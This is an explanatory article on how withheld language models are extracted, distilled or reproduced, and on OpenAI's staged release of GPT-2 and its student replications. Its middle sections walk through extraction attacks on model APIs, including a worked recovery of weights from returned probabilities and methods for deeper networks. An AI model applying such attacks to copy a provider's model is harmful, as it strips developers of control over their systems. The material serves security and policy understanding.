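# Stealing and reproducing withheld language models, and the case for not releasing full weights

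## What is withheld, and the ways to obtain it

A language model is a program that predicts text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that training produces. Anyone who has the weights and the code to run them can use and alter the model without anyone's permission. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A withheld model is one that its developer has announced, or sells access to, without releasing the weights. Users usually reach a withheld model through an API, an interface that sends their text to the developer's servers and returns the output.

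Withholding became a public controversy in 2019, when OpenAI held back the larger versions of its model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. Developers have since defended withholding by arguing that models are expensive and competitors would profit from them, and that a model in everyone's hands is more dangerous than one behind an API. Both arguments depend on it being hard for outsiders to get the model, or one as good, in another way. How hard it is depends on what the developer withholds, so this section begins with what a language model computes.

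### From text to probabilities

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, its vocabulary. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, puts the average at about four tokens for every three words. LLaMA, a family of models from Meta, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and GPT-4 one of roughly 100,000. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary that it might come next. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, write the computation in one line:

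$$f(p) = \mathrm{softmax}(W \cdot g(p))$$

Here *p* is the text so far. The function *g* contains nearly all of the network and outputs the hidden state, a list of numbers that represents the text. The length of this list is the hidden dimension, which ranges from 4,096 to 8,192 across versions of LLaMA. The matrix *W* turns the hidden state into one raw score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

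Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, "mat", "sofa" and "moon", and that after "the cat sat on the" their logits were 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials of these logits are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A token's logprob is the logarithm of its probability, so the logprob of "mat" is about −0.41. To write a sentence, the program picks a token (commonly at random, in proportion to the probabilities), adds it to the text and runs the model again.

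The same probabilities supply the usual measure of how badly a model predicts text, its perplexity. Take a passage of four tokens to which a model gave, as each came up, the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, the fourth root of that is 1/4, and the perplexity is the inverse, 4. The model was on average as unsure as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. For *n* tokens the formula is

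$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i\right)$$

A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Two models can have equal perplexity on a passage and still make different predictions for many of its words, so matching perplexity is evidence that the models have similar ability, but not that one is a copy of the other.

### What a developer can keep back

Besides the weights, a developer may withhold the training data, the training code, and the model's size and architecture (the arrangement of its layers). Carlini and colleagues point out that OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 gave no details of model size, hardware, training compute, data or method, and that Google's paper on PaLM 2 left out the model's size and architecture.

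Some of these secrets are easier to keep than others. RAND argued that weights are the most practical to guard, since they fill a very large file (terabytes, on outside estimates for GPT-4) and few people need to read all of it. An engineer can remember an architecture, and many engineers must know it to do their jobs. Training data often come from public websites or commercial sellers, whom the developer does not control. Know-how is harder still to contain. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes it as scattered across code, documents, conversations and memories. The paper also reports that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a result that takes eight units of computation today would take one unit in two years, even without any theft.

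A developer who sells access must also decide how much of each output to show. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) lists what a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into classes, can return, from least to most revealing: the winning label alone, the label with its score, the scores of the few most likely classes, the scores of all classes, and the raw logits. Each step up generally makes the model easier to copy. A language-model API can similarly return plain text alone or add logprobs for some or all tokens. It may also offer a logit bias, a setting that lets the user raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. Many recent models also write a reasoning trace, intermediate text that leads up to the final answer, which the developer can show, summarise or hide.

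### Three routes to a withheld model

Reproduction means training a new model of similar ability from published information, without querying the original. It requires the same things the first developer needed, namely data, algorithms and computing power. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The new model has different weights and makes its own mistakes, but it may work as well as the original for many purposes.

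Stealing the weight file gives a thief the model itself, but requires a way into the developer's systems, such as a software flaw, a stolen password or a bribed employee. The thief then needs only the architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal, and enough computing power to run the model. In 2024 RAND put the cost of that computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. Training a model costs far more, which is the economic case for protecting the file. RAND also reported that at least one of the most capable models of the time, and arguably two, had already leaked irretrievably.

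Model extraction, or model stealing, lies between the two. The attacker sends queries to the model and learns from the replies. The US standards agency NIST (2025) distinguishes three techniques: computing weights algebraically (direct extraction), training a model on the replies (learning methods), and exploiting physical traces such as electromagnetic emissions from the machine. An attacker with only API access can use just the first two. Direct extraction recovers the actual values of some of the original's weights, which is called parameter recovery, while learning methods produce an imitation, a new set of weights that behaves more or less like the original. The attacker needs an account, money for the queries and, for imitation, a model of their own to train. RAND lists extraction among its 38 ways of attacking a weight file, but even successful extraction seldom yields anything like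 the file.

### Accuracy and fidelity

Jagielski and colleagues distinguish two standards for judging a copy. Accuracy is the share of inputs on which the copy gives the correct answer. Fidelity is the share on which it gives the same answer as the original, right or wrong. Suppose a withheld model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly. A copy that repeats all its answers, including the ten errors, has an accuracy of 90% and a fidelity of 100%. If a copy instead answers every question correctly, its accuracy is 100% but its fidelity is only 90%, because it differs from the original on the ten questions the original got wrong.

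Accuracy matters most to someone who wants a free substitute for a paid service, while someone who wants to attack the original, for example by searching the copy for inputs that will fool both models, needs fidelity, because errors the two models don't share are useless for the attack. Measured fidelity also depends on which inputs one tests. The strictest form of fidelity is functional equivalence, where the two models agree on every possible input.

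Two functionally equivalent networks can still have different weights. In a common kind of network, doubling all the weights that lead into a unit and halving those that lead out leaves every output unchanged, as does reordering the units within a layer. No number of queries can distinguish such networks, so queries can at most identify a family of interchangeable ones, though this hardly matters to a user of the model.

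Accuracy is much easier to obtain than fidelity. In one experiment, Jagielski and colleagues simulated an attacker with 73,257 unlabelled photographs of house numbers. They queried the target on 250 of them and trained a copy on those answers and the remaining photographs. The copy was right 95.8% of the time, against the target's 97.4%. Randomness in training limits fidelity. The same team repeatedly trained copies on one fixed set of answers about pictures of clothing, varying only random elements such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. The copies agreed with the target on 93.4% of ordinary test images. Matching the target's random elements raised this only to 93.7%, because the processors also introduce small variations. Without that matching, agreement on images of random noise fell to about 60%. These were small image classifiers, and the exact limit will differ for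 other models, but the same sources of variation affect any copy made by training.

### Solving for the parameters

The algebraic method goes back to *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016). Companies such as Amazon and Google had begun letting customers upload data, train a model on the company's machines and query it for a fee. Many of these models were logistic regressions, among the simplest in use. A logistic regression multiplies each input number by a weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias) to get a logit *t*, and converts *t* into a probability, 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*t*</sup>). The logit can be recovered from a probability *p* as ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), so each reply from the API gives a linear equation in the unknown weights and bias. A model with *d* inputs has *d* weights and one bias, so *d* + 1 suitable queries are enough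 to find them all.

Take a model with two inputs, weights 2 and −1, and bias 0.5. The attacker knows none of these numbers and sends three queries:

| Input | Probability returned | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.622 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.924 | 2.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0.378 | −0.5 |

When both inputs are zero, the weights have no effect, so the logit of 0.5 is the bias. Setting only the first input to 1 raises the logit from 0.5 to 2.5, so the first weight is 2. Setting only the second to 1 lowers it from 0.5 to −0.5, so the second weight is −1. The attacker now has the model and can use it without paying for more queries.

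The attack is less accurate when the API rounds its probabilities more coarsely. From probabilities rounded to three decimals, the attacker recovers the weights to within about 0.004. If the API had rounded to one decimal (0.6, 0.9 and 0.4), the same steps would have given only a rough copy, with weights of about 1.79 and −0.81 and a bias of 0.41. Tramèr and colleagues found that returning only labels slows the attack but doesn't stop it. Their label-only methods needed up to a hundred times as many queries, but for several kinds of model they still produced copies that matched the target on more than 99% of inputs.

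On the researchers' two-class test models, the attack needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most, which would have cost less than ten cents at Google's prices. They also extracted a model from Amazon's live service in 70 seconds with 650 queries. They had trained the models they attacked themselves, in their own accounts. The number of queries depends on the number of parameters, not on the size of the training set, so spending more on training data gives the owner no extra protection.

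### Why a deep network is harder

Subtraction no longer recovers the weights if the network has even one hidden layer. The input passes through one set of weights, a nonlinear step and a second set of weights, and the attacker sees only the combined effect. Tramèr and colleagues attacked such a network, with 20 hidden units and 2,225 unknown parameters, by adjusting a candidate until its outputs fitted the replies. This method can get stuck on a candidate that fits better than similar ones but is still wrong. Their copy agreed with the target on 94.3% of random inputs after 1,112 queries and on 99.99% after 11,125.

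Jagielski and colleagues found a more exact method for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and turn negative ones into zero. If the attacker moves the input along a straight line, the output follows straight segments, with a bend wherever a unit switches on or off. The attacker can compare the slopes on the two sides of a bend to find that unit's incoming weights, except for their sign, which takes a further step. Once the attacker has the whole first layer, they can solve for the second with ordinary algebra. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) extended the approach to deeper networks, recovering the layers one by one.

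Extraction also has theoretical limits. A network can be built to output zero everywhere except in a tiny region, and only a query that lands in that region reveals what happens there. Jagielski and colleagues proved that for a certain class of small networks, the number of queries needed grows exponentially with the width. If each input can take 256 values, as in ordinary images, a network only 30 units wide could require about 256<sup>10</sup> queries (a 25-digit number). They also showed that checking whether two networks are equivalent is in general computationally intractable, even with both sets of weights in hand. NIST loosely cites this as a result about extraction itself, but the theorem is about checking equivalence. Both results describe worst cases, which useful models need not resemble.

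Carlini and colleagues list more mundane obstacles to extracting commercial language models. The input is a sequence of tokens, so an attacker cannot change it by a tiny amount and look for a bend in the output. Most of the units are not ReLUs, and the layers contain other components that the algebra does not cover. The models are also orders of magnitude larger than any that researchers had extracted, and their outputs have limited precision. Carlini and colleagues' own attack started from the output end and recovered only the final layer of some commercial models.

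### Distillation

Imitation requires no algebra. Its main technique, distillation, began as a way for developers to transfer the ability of a large, slow model to a small one that took less computation to run. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) gave the name to their method of training a small model, the student, on the outputs of a large one, the teacher. They credited Rich Caruana and his collaborators with an earlier version. They observed that people tend to identify a model's knowledge with the values of its weights, and proposed identifying it instead with the mapping from inputs to outputs. On that view, a developer who withholds the weights but sells the outputs is still gradually releasing the knowledge.

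The outputs contain more information than just the right answers. A good image classifier gives a picture of a BMW a very small chance of being a garbage truck and a far smaller chance of being a carrot, and those ratios show the student which things are similar. To make these small probabilities easier to learn from, Hinton and colleagues divided the logits by a number, called the temperature, before applying softmax. At a temperature of 2, the earlier example's logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19 instead of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, which gives the less likely tokens more weight.

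Hinton and colleagues tested distillation on handwritten digits. A large network, the teacher, made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. The smaller network made only 74 when it also learned to match the teacher's softened probabilities. They then removed every 3 from the training material of the smaller network, the student. After they corrected one bias term, it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, though it had learned about 3s only from the probabilities the teacher assigned to images of other digits. Hinton and colleagues owned their teacher and could read all its probabilities. An outsider who distils a language model through an API may get only the text, one sampled token at each step, and then needs many more answers to make up for the missing probabilities.

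## 2019: OpenAI withholds GPT-2 and releases it in stages

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI, an American AI laboratory, announced GPT-2 in a post titled *Better language models and their implications* and said there that it would not release the model. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters (chiefly weights), more than ten times as many as its predecessor, GPT. OpenAI trained it to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from eight million web pages. To find pages of reasonable quality, OpenAI followed links that users of the discussion site Reddit had posted and other users had rated well.

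GPT-2 used an old method on a larger scale, with much better results. It lowered the record perplexity on WikiText-2, a standard test made of Wikipedia articles, from 39.14 to 18.34 without training on the test's own material. The public took more notice of its writing. It could continue an opening sentence or two into a page of fairly coherent prose, such as a news report about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. OpenAI estimated that about half of its attempts were reasonable on familiar subjects like Brexit, and said that it could do badly on technical ones. The model also repeated itself, changed subject abruptly and sometimes described fires burning under water.

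OpenAI published a technical paper, the smallest of four versions of the model, and code for generating text with it. It withheld the three larger versions, the training data and the training code. Its stated reason was that people might use the full model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, fill social media with abusive or faked posts, or mass-produce spam and phishing messages. People already did all of this by hand, and OpenAI worried that generated text would make it cheaper.

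OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure it was right. It acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the model and publish their own version. It expected withholding the model to limit, at first, how many organisations might do so, and to give the field time to discuss the consequences. OpenAI therefore claimed only to be delaying the spread of such models.

### Four releases in nine months

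OpenAI released the rest of GPT-2 over the following nine months:

| 2019 | Version released | What else OpenAI published |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Technical paper, code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four versions, part of the training data, a simple detector of GPT-2 text |
| August | 774 million | A report on the release, a template agreement for sharing models |
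| November | 1.5 billion | An updated report, a better detector |

The early posts call the first two versions 117M and 345M, but they are the same models.

OpenAI introduced the term "staged release" in its May update. In February it had promised only to discuss its strategy publicly again in six months. OpenAI reasoned that larger versions write more coherent text and so carry more risk, and that it could learn from how people used a small version before deciding on the next. In May it judged the 355-million-parameter version substantially less risky than the full model. It also said that many others could already train a model as good, so its release decisions depended partly on what outsiders could do without its help.

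Watching a small model doesn't reveal abilities that only a larger version has, so OpenAI gave research partners early access to the larger versions. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), which OpenAI published in August and updated in November, describes four partnerships. Cornell University studied whether people believe generated text, and the Middlebury Institute's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism (CTEC) studied its use for propaganda. The University of Oregon worked on bias, and the University of Texas at Austin worked on detection.

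Under the agreements, a partner could use the model only for purposes listed in its contract, could not pass it on or use it commercially, and had to report to OpenAI every four weeks. It had to send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it to a publisher and could not publish without OpenAI's written approval, which OpenAI could refuse only on safety grounds. The agreements limited OpenAI's liability but not the partner's. OpenAI negotiated each agreement separately, which was slow, and every further partner made a leak more likely. The terms also gave OpenAI some control over whether evidence about its own decision was published. The partners' studies were therefore not fully independent of OpenAI, though nothing indicates that it suppressed a finding.

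### The search for misuse

Solaiman and colleagues sorted potential misusers into three tiers by skill and resources. The lowest tier consisted of people with little skill and few resources, who might act from ideology or curiosity. The middle tier consisted of competent programmers who could build a malicious product, such as a spam tool. The top tier consisted of "advanced persistent threats", a security term for skilled, well-funded, often state-backed groups with long-term aims.

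OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. After the February announcement, it found people talking about misusing GPT-2, and a few explicit plans. These people showed little understanding of machine learning, and the talk, which OpenAI attributed to the press coverage, had declined by the time of the May release. By November OpenAI had seen some discussion of spam and phishing, but no one writing code or instructions for either.

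Monitoring works for people who plan in public, but it was weakest for the actors Solaiman and colleagues considered most dangerous. They wrote that the top tier of actors was the most likely to have both the means and the motive to misuse GPT-2, that its activities are notoriously hard to observe, and that OpenAI could not devote significant resources to it. They also knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models.

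CTEC studied misuse by attempting it. Its researchers collected extremist writing of four kinds (white supremacist, Marxist-Leninist, anarchist and jihadist) and fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-2 on each, training it further on that text alone. They had each copy complete the phrase "The greatest danger facing the world today is", then repeatedly fed the last sentence of the result back in until they had four connected passages. Each copy soon used the vocabulary of its sources, and a program could sort the outputs by ideology. Some output did not fit the ideology, as when the white supremacist copy called for the destruction of Christianity. The experiment showed that a group with some technical skill could build a system to generate propaganda automatically, but not that any group had done so or that the propaganda would persuade anyone.

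### Would readers believe it?

Sarah Kreps of Cornell and her collaborator Miles McCain tested whether people found GPT-2's news stories credible. In their early work, GPT-2 continued a real *New York Times* article from its first paragraph or two, and a person chose the most readable results to show to readers. Solaiman and colleagues say in one place that these were the best three or four of 20 outputs, and in another that they were the best two or three of 25, so readers saw at most a fifth of what the model wrote.

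Readers rated the selected stories from the 355-million version credible about 66% of the time and those from the two larger versions around 75% of the time, which was statistically similar to the real article. Other groups of readers gave somewhat different results. OpenAI's August announcement, *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, cited a group in which 72% found the generated articles credible and 83% the real ones. In the same post, OpenAI released the 774-million version and said that such results made it more cautious about releasing language models.

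Propagandists can hire editors too, so hand-picking does not make the experiment unrealistic. But a model saves much less labour if an editor has to read 20 drafts to find three usable ones than if every draft can be published, and OpenAI had originally worried about cheap text in large quantities. Kreps and McCain therefore ran a follow-up in which nobody selected the stories. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three versions, all from the first sentence of a *Times* article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship, and a program removed stray advertisements and similar debris. For each version, about 200 people read one story each and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was, from 1 to 4. The researchers added up the three ratings and rescaled the total to run from 1 to 10.

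The average scores were 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. If the rescaling was linear, these are equivalent to about 2.7, 2.9 and 3.0 on the original four-point scale. The gap between the two largest versions was not statistically significant, though the best stories from the full model scored higher than the best from the 774-million version. The follow-up corrected an impression from the hand-picked samples, in which the 774-million version had sometimes beaten the full model. It reported no score for the real article, so readers cannot tell from it how far unselected text fell short of the *Times*.

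The readers' comments were in some ways more worrying than the scores. Many noticed errors but explained them away because the story as a whole seemed plausible. One reader, however, objected that a story from the smallest version mentioned two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. Some suspected "fake news". None wrote that a machine might be the author, but the question they were answering did not ask about authorship.

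In *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate*, the published version of this research, Kreps, McCain and Brundage (2020) also tested stories on contentious foreign policy issues and found that they did little to shift readers' attitudes. Miles Brundage, the third author, worked at OpenAI and had helped to write its release report. Kreps and colleagues disclose both facts, as well as their early access to GPT-2 under a non-disclosure agreement.

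### Objections in 2019

By then the decision had been controversial for more than a year. Jeremy Howard of fast.ai, a group that teaches machine learning, responded the day after the announcement with *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019), which began by estimating the cost of reproducing the model. GPT had needed eight graphics processors for a month, so he assumed that a model ten times the size would need 80. Renting a server with eight processors cost $7.34 an hour, or about $5,300 a month, so ten servers would cost roughly $50,000. He doubled this to allow for trial and error. Alternatively, a team could buy eight processors and a machine to house them for about $20,000, and take ten months.

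Howard therefore thought that withholding the model would give society a couple of months to prepare, which he welcomed. He compared it to the computer security practice of warning people about a flaw before publishing the details. But he expected the most serious misuse to come from foreign governments running disinformation campaigns, for whom $100,000 is a small sum. He thought withholding would barely hinder them, while small organisations that wanted to study the model or build defences would not have access to it. He ended undecided, because release would bring misuse sooner but also strengthen defences.

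OpenAI released material to help people defend against GPT-2 without releasing the full model. The May release included about 250,000 sample outputs for each version and setting, enough to train a detector. Solaiman and colleagues agreed that access to a model helps people defend against it, but argued that access also enables misuse and that no defence is impenetrable. The samples were less useful for studying fine-tuned models. When OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews, one of its own detectors fell to 76% accuracy, on a test where guessing would score 50%.

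Hugh Zhang made the fullest case for release in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), published in the online magazine The Gradient. Zhang divided dangerous technologies into the destructive, such as nuclear weapons, and the deceptive, such as faked photographs. He argued that society has to restrict access to nuclear weapons because knowing about them doesn't protect anyone, but that a deception loses most of its power once people know it is possible. Stalin could deceive people by erasing his enemies from photographs because few knew that photographs could be faked. Photoshop later let anyone fake a photograph, and society learned to be sceptical. Zhang concluded that OpenAI should publicise GPT-2's abilities as widely as possible, and that people would learn more from using the model than from reading a research post.

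OpenAI agreed that the public would have to become more sceptical of text. But a person needs time to make each convincing fake in Photoshop, and a language model has no such limit. Brundage made this point on the day of the announcement in 80,000 Hours' *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope of keeping up with AI advances*, a podcast interview with three OpenAI staff, when he said that GPT-2 was impressive for its speed and scale as well as its coherence. A reader who knows that machines can write comments still cannot tell which of a thousand comments came from people. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, a reply to Zhang in the same magazine, also disputed the comparison with Photoshop.

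Zhang also argued that none of the samples was good enough for a malicious user to publish directly. This argument weakened when Alec Radford of OpenAI pointed out that Zhang had linked to the wrong page of raw outputs. Zhang added a correction saying that the raw samples were much closer to the selected ones. Unselected stories later received middling to good credibility scores in the Cornell follow-up.

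Zhang's complaint about verification was harder to answer. Researchers check a surprising claim by running the model themselves. Zhang did not doubt OpenAI's results, but he feared that other laboratories would copy its secrecy and that some of them would exaggerate. Between February and November, outsiders could test the smaller versions and read samples from the full model, but only OpenAI's partners could test the full model. Zhang would have accepted a short delay if OpenAI had committed to a release date, which it would not do. In August, OpenAI planned to release the full model within a few months, unless partners' findings or misuse of the 774-million-parameter version led it to reconsider.

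Other critics accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. Howard reported that many academics saw GPT-2 as nothing special and the secrecy as a way to generate hype. In the podcast, Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, compared OpenAI to a lawn-mower company that opens its advertising by saying its mower leaks a little oil. He said OpenAI had put the danger first because journalists felt the subject got too little coverage, and it hoped to improve the discussion. Brundage said others had withheld results before, but OpenAI differed in citing misuse as its reason and explaining its decision openly. Their colleague Amanda Askell added that people who disagreed with the decision could at least see roughly how OpenAI had reached it. Clark's answer concedes that OpenAI used the danger to attract the press, but the Cornell and CTEC results suggest that OpenAI had not invented the danger.

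Publicity could also encourage others to replicate the model. Varshney, Keskar and Socher (2019), in *Pretrained AI Models*, pointed out that OpenAI had continued its research and announced its success, withholding only the finished model. Knowing that something is possible often spurs others more than a description of how to do it. OpenAI had conceded in February that nobody could control the underlying techniques without slowing AI research as a whole. Its announcement gave other laboratories reason to repeat the experiment, and its technical paper explained much of how to do so.

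### Security through obscurity

By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip company NVIDIA had trained a GPT-2 model with 8.3 billion parameters. Two student projects had also reproduced the model, and one had published the result. When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November, it noted that others had already released larger models and said it had kept to its schedule partly to give the field a complete example of a staged release. In the accompanying report, Solaiman and colleagues conceded that "security through obscurity", or relying on attackers not knowing how a thing works, was no longer a valid strategy. OpenAI had described the model and released a smaller version, so motivated people could replicate the results whether or not it released the rest.

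Staged release could still make misuse harder for a while. Between February and November, someone who could run a large model but not train one had only the smaller versions. Solaiman and colleagues expected this to affect mainly the low and middle tiers of misusers. The monitors had found that these people lacked the skill to do much more than talk, although a ready-made, full-size model might have lowered the skill they needed. For a government or a rich criminal group, the obstacle was at most the price that Howard had calculated. The delay also gave researchers time to produce the credibility studies, the detectors and a template agreement for sharing models.

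A weakness of staged release is that each released model becomes the baseline for judging the next. OpenAI justified the November release partly by the model's small gain in credibility over the 774-million-parameter version, which was 0.19 points on the Cornell scale. The gain over the 355-million-parameter version was 0.84 points. A developer who compares each new model only with the latest public one can approve a series of small increases in risk that add up to an increase it would have refused.

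In November OpenAI also reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". This is weak evidence that withholding worked. If the missing weights had been what held misusers back, misuse should have appeared as larger versions came out, but the monitors saw no such change after May or August. GPT-2 may have been a poor tool for misuse. Solaiman and colleagues observed that it was still difficult to get the model to produce convincing messages reliably without much human supervision. The 774-million-parameter version had also been public for only about three months, too short a time for a campaign to be planned, run and discovered, and the monitors could not see the most capable groups. Findings from before November also could not show the effects of releasing the full model.

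Later evidence suggests that OpenAI foresaw a real kind of misuse but acted before it could observe it. *Truth, Lies, and Automation*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that five short messages written by GPT-3, the next model in the series, and selected by a person could shift survey respondents' views on sanctions against China. According to PsyPost's *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility*, the Russian propaganda site DC Weekly later used AI to publish more articles and cover nearly twice as wide a range of topics.

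## 2019: Students rebuild GPT-2

OpenAI held back the full GPT-2 until November 2019. By August, students at two universities had trained models of the same size from its published description. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich who had never used a transformer (GPT-2's type of network), announced his model in June. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, master's students at Brown University with no experience of language modelling, released theirs in August. Google gave both projects free use of its processors through a programme for researchers.

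The students could read OpenAI's paper, run its text-generating code and inspect its smaller models, which had the same design as the full model but fewer and narrower layers. This made the architecture easy to reproduce, but they lacked the training data, the training code and some settings that the paper did not mention.

### From Reddit links to a training set

OpenAI had said that its data came from web pages linked from Reddit, but had given few details of how it cleaned them. *OpenGPT-2* describes how Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues rebuilt the collection. They extracted every link with more than three upvotes from a public archive of Reddit posts. They discarded links to videos, PDFs and style sheets, which contain little usable text. They also left out Wikipedia, because standard tests draw on it and training a model on test material inflates its score. One program then extracted the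 article text from each page, and another kept only the pages in English.

The group next removed near-copies, such as one news agency story on fifty websites, so that the model wouldn't be trained on the same text many times. They split each document into overlapping runs of five successive words or tokens and removed documents with a similarity above 0.5 to another. Similarity is usually the number of runs two documents share, divided by the number of distinct runs across both. For example, a page of 500 words has 496 runs. Changing one word in the middle alters five of them, so the two versions share 491 of 501 distinct runs and have a similarity of 0.98. Comparing every pair in a collection of eight million pages, the size of OpenAI's, would take about 32 trillion comparisons. The group avoided this with locality-sensitive hashing, which gives each document a short code that tends to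 match the codes of similar documents. Only documents with matching codes then need to be compared.

Finally, they dropped documents of fewer than 128 tokens, which tended to be incoherent, and published the result as OpenWebText. They could not tell whether their filters matched OpenAI's, but a sample of data that OpenAI released showed that the length limits differed. Documents in the sample ran from 40 to 1,024 tokens, while OpenWebText had a minimum of 128 and no maximum.

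Leahy collected his data in much the same way, with newer links and only one of the two text-extraction programs that OpenAI had used. The paper did not explain how OpenAI had fed the text to the model, so he guessed that it had joined its documents end to end with a marker between them. He also added his own idea of drawing, 70% of the time, only on documents of at least 512 tokens.

### Leahy's model

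*Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (Leahy, 2019) lists two training settings that Leahy was unsure of. One was dropout, which randomly switches off units during training so that the network does not rely too heavily on any of them. The other was the learning-rate schedule, which determines how far each training step moves the weights and how that distance changes over time. Leahy also used a different optimizer, the procedure that turns the model's errors into changes in its weights. He could not fit Adam, the usual optimizer, into the processors' memory alongside a model of this size, so he used Adafactor, which needs less memory.

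Leahy put about 200 hours into the project, most of them in April and May, and spent 600 to 800 euros on building the dataset, testing the code and running experiments. He spent much of that time learning the tools. Google's documentation described a way to link several processors together, but after hours of looking for his own mistake, he discovered that nobody had written that code. The final training run took about a week, with interruptions, on a machine that he believed was more powerful than OpenAI's.

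On 6 June he published his code, instructions for building the dataset and two smaller models. He treated release of the full model as the default and left it to objectors to change his mind: he would publish the weights on 1 July unless someone showed him a convincing reason not to. OpenAI then helped him to evaluate the model properly. A week after the announcement, Leahy (2019), in *Addendum*, gave the results as perplexities (lower is better):

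| Test | GPT-2 | Leahy's model |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText2 (Wikipedia articles) | 18.67 | 43.79 |
| LAMBADA (the last word of a passage) | 8.63 | 109.47 |
| PTB (newspaper text) | 36.51 | 202.29 |

On LAMBADA, Leahy's model had nearly 13 times the perplexity of GPT-2. Leahy doubted that his model generated text even as well as the smallest GPT-2.

He had not noticed earlier because his evaluation was faulty. He had let training and test data mix and used metrics whose mathematics he did not understand. The samples he had shown people came from a version about halfway through training. He had assumed that he would get the same model if he used the same amount of hardware and his code followed the paper as closely as possible.

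Leahy's failure is the best evidence from 2019 that withholding the training code made reproduction harder. He had the architecture, a similar dataset and at least as much computing power, but the remaining differences were enough to ruin the result. He believed that he had found the faults and that they were easy to fix, but he chose not to try, so it is unknown how much longer the differences would have delayed him.

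The poor result at first inclined him towards release, since most of the safety worries no longer applied. He decided against it on 13 June, after talking to other researchers. One reason was practical, because someone could continue training from his weights and reach a good model with less computation than starting afresh. The other, he said, was symbolic. He expected that somebody would eventually succeed in building such a model, and he wanted cooperation to be the normal practice by then, but the precedent he set lasted ten weeks. He gave up little by withholding the weights, because the model was weak, and he kept little from anyone, because his code was already public.

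### OpenGPT-2

Gokaslan and colleagues published their 1.5-billion-parameter model, OpenGPT-2, on 22 August 2019, more than two months before OpenAI released the original. They avoided most of Leahy's guesswork by borrowing the training code for Grover, a model that writes news articles, which researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence had presented in May. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) report in *Defending Against Neural Fake News* that they gave Grover the same architecture as GPT-2, in sizes up to 1.5 billion parameters, and trained it on 120 gigabytes of news.

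Grover learns to produce any part of an article (the headline, author, date, website or body) from the other parts. The Brown group replaced this objective with GPT-2's simpler one of predicting the next token, kept most of Grover's other settings and trained the model on OpenWebText. They reported perplexities similar to GPT-2's on most test datasets. They could not be sure they were measuring in the same way, because they had tried several times to reach GPT-2's developers about details of the model and its evaluation and had failed. They still came far closer to GPT-2's results than Leahy had, most likely because they used Grover's tested settings.

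The group valued the computing time for a training run at about $50,000, the same figure Jeremy Howard had reached. Training the largest version of Grover had cost about $25,000, for two weeks on 256 of Google's processor cores at 30 cents per core-hour, and collecting the data had cost another $10,000.

Gokaslan and colleagues defended releasing the weights by arguing that OpenAI's strategy depended on GPT-2 being hard to replicate. They said that because two master's students had replicated it, an "overwhelming number of interested parties" could do the same. This overstates what the replication showed, since few people receive $50,000 of free computing, and the students had needed Grover's code as well as OpenAI's paper. But governments and large criminal groups could pay for the computing, and OpenAI considered them the most dangerous misusers.

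Publishing a model can do harm even when some people can already train it, because publication gives it to people who cannot. A spammer who could run GPT-2 but not train it gained nothing from a university's ability to train it until the university put the weights online. Each of the groups that had replicated GPT-2 by August could have argued that withholding its copy was pointless because the others had copies too. If even one group acted on that argument, the model would become public.

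### Does a public generator help to detect fakes?

The Brown group's other argument came from Grover, which Zellers and colleagues had built to study machine-written propaganda. Grover was good at writing it. When people rated how trustworthy articles seemed on a scale from 1 to 3, articles from known propaganda websites averaged 2.19, and Grover's versions, generated from the same headlines and other details, averaged 2.42.

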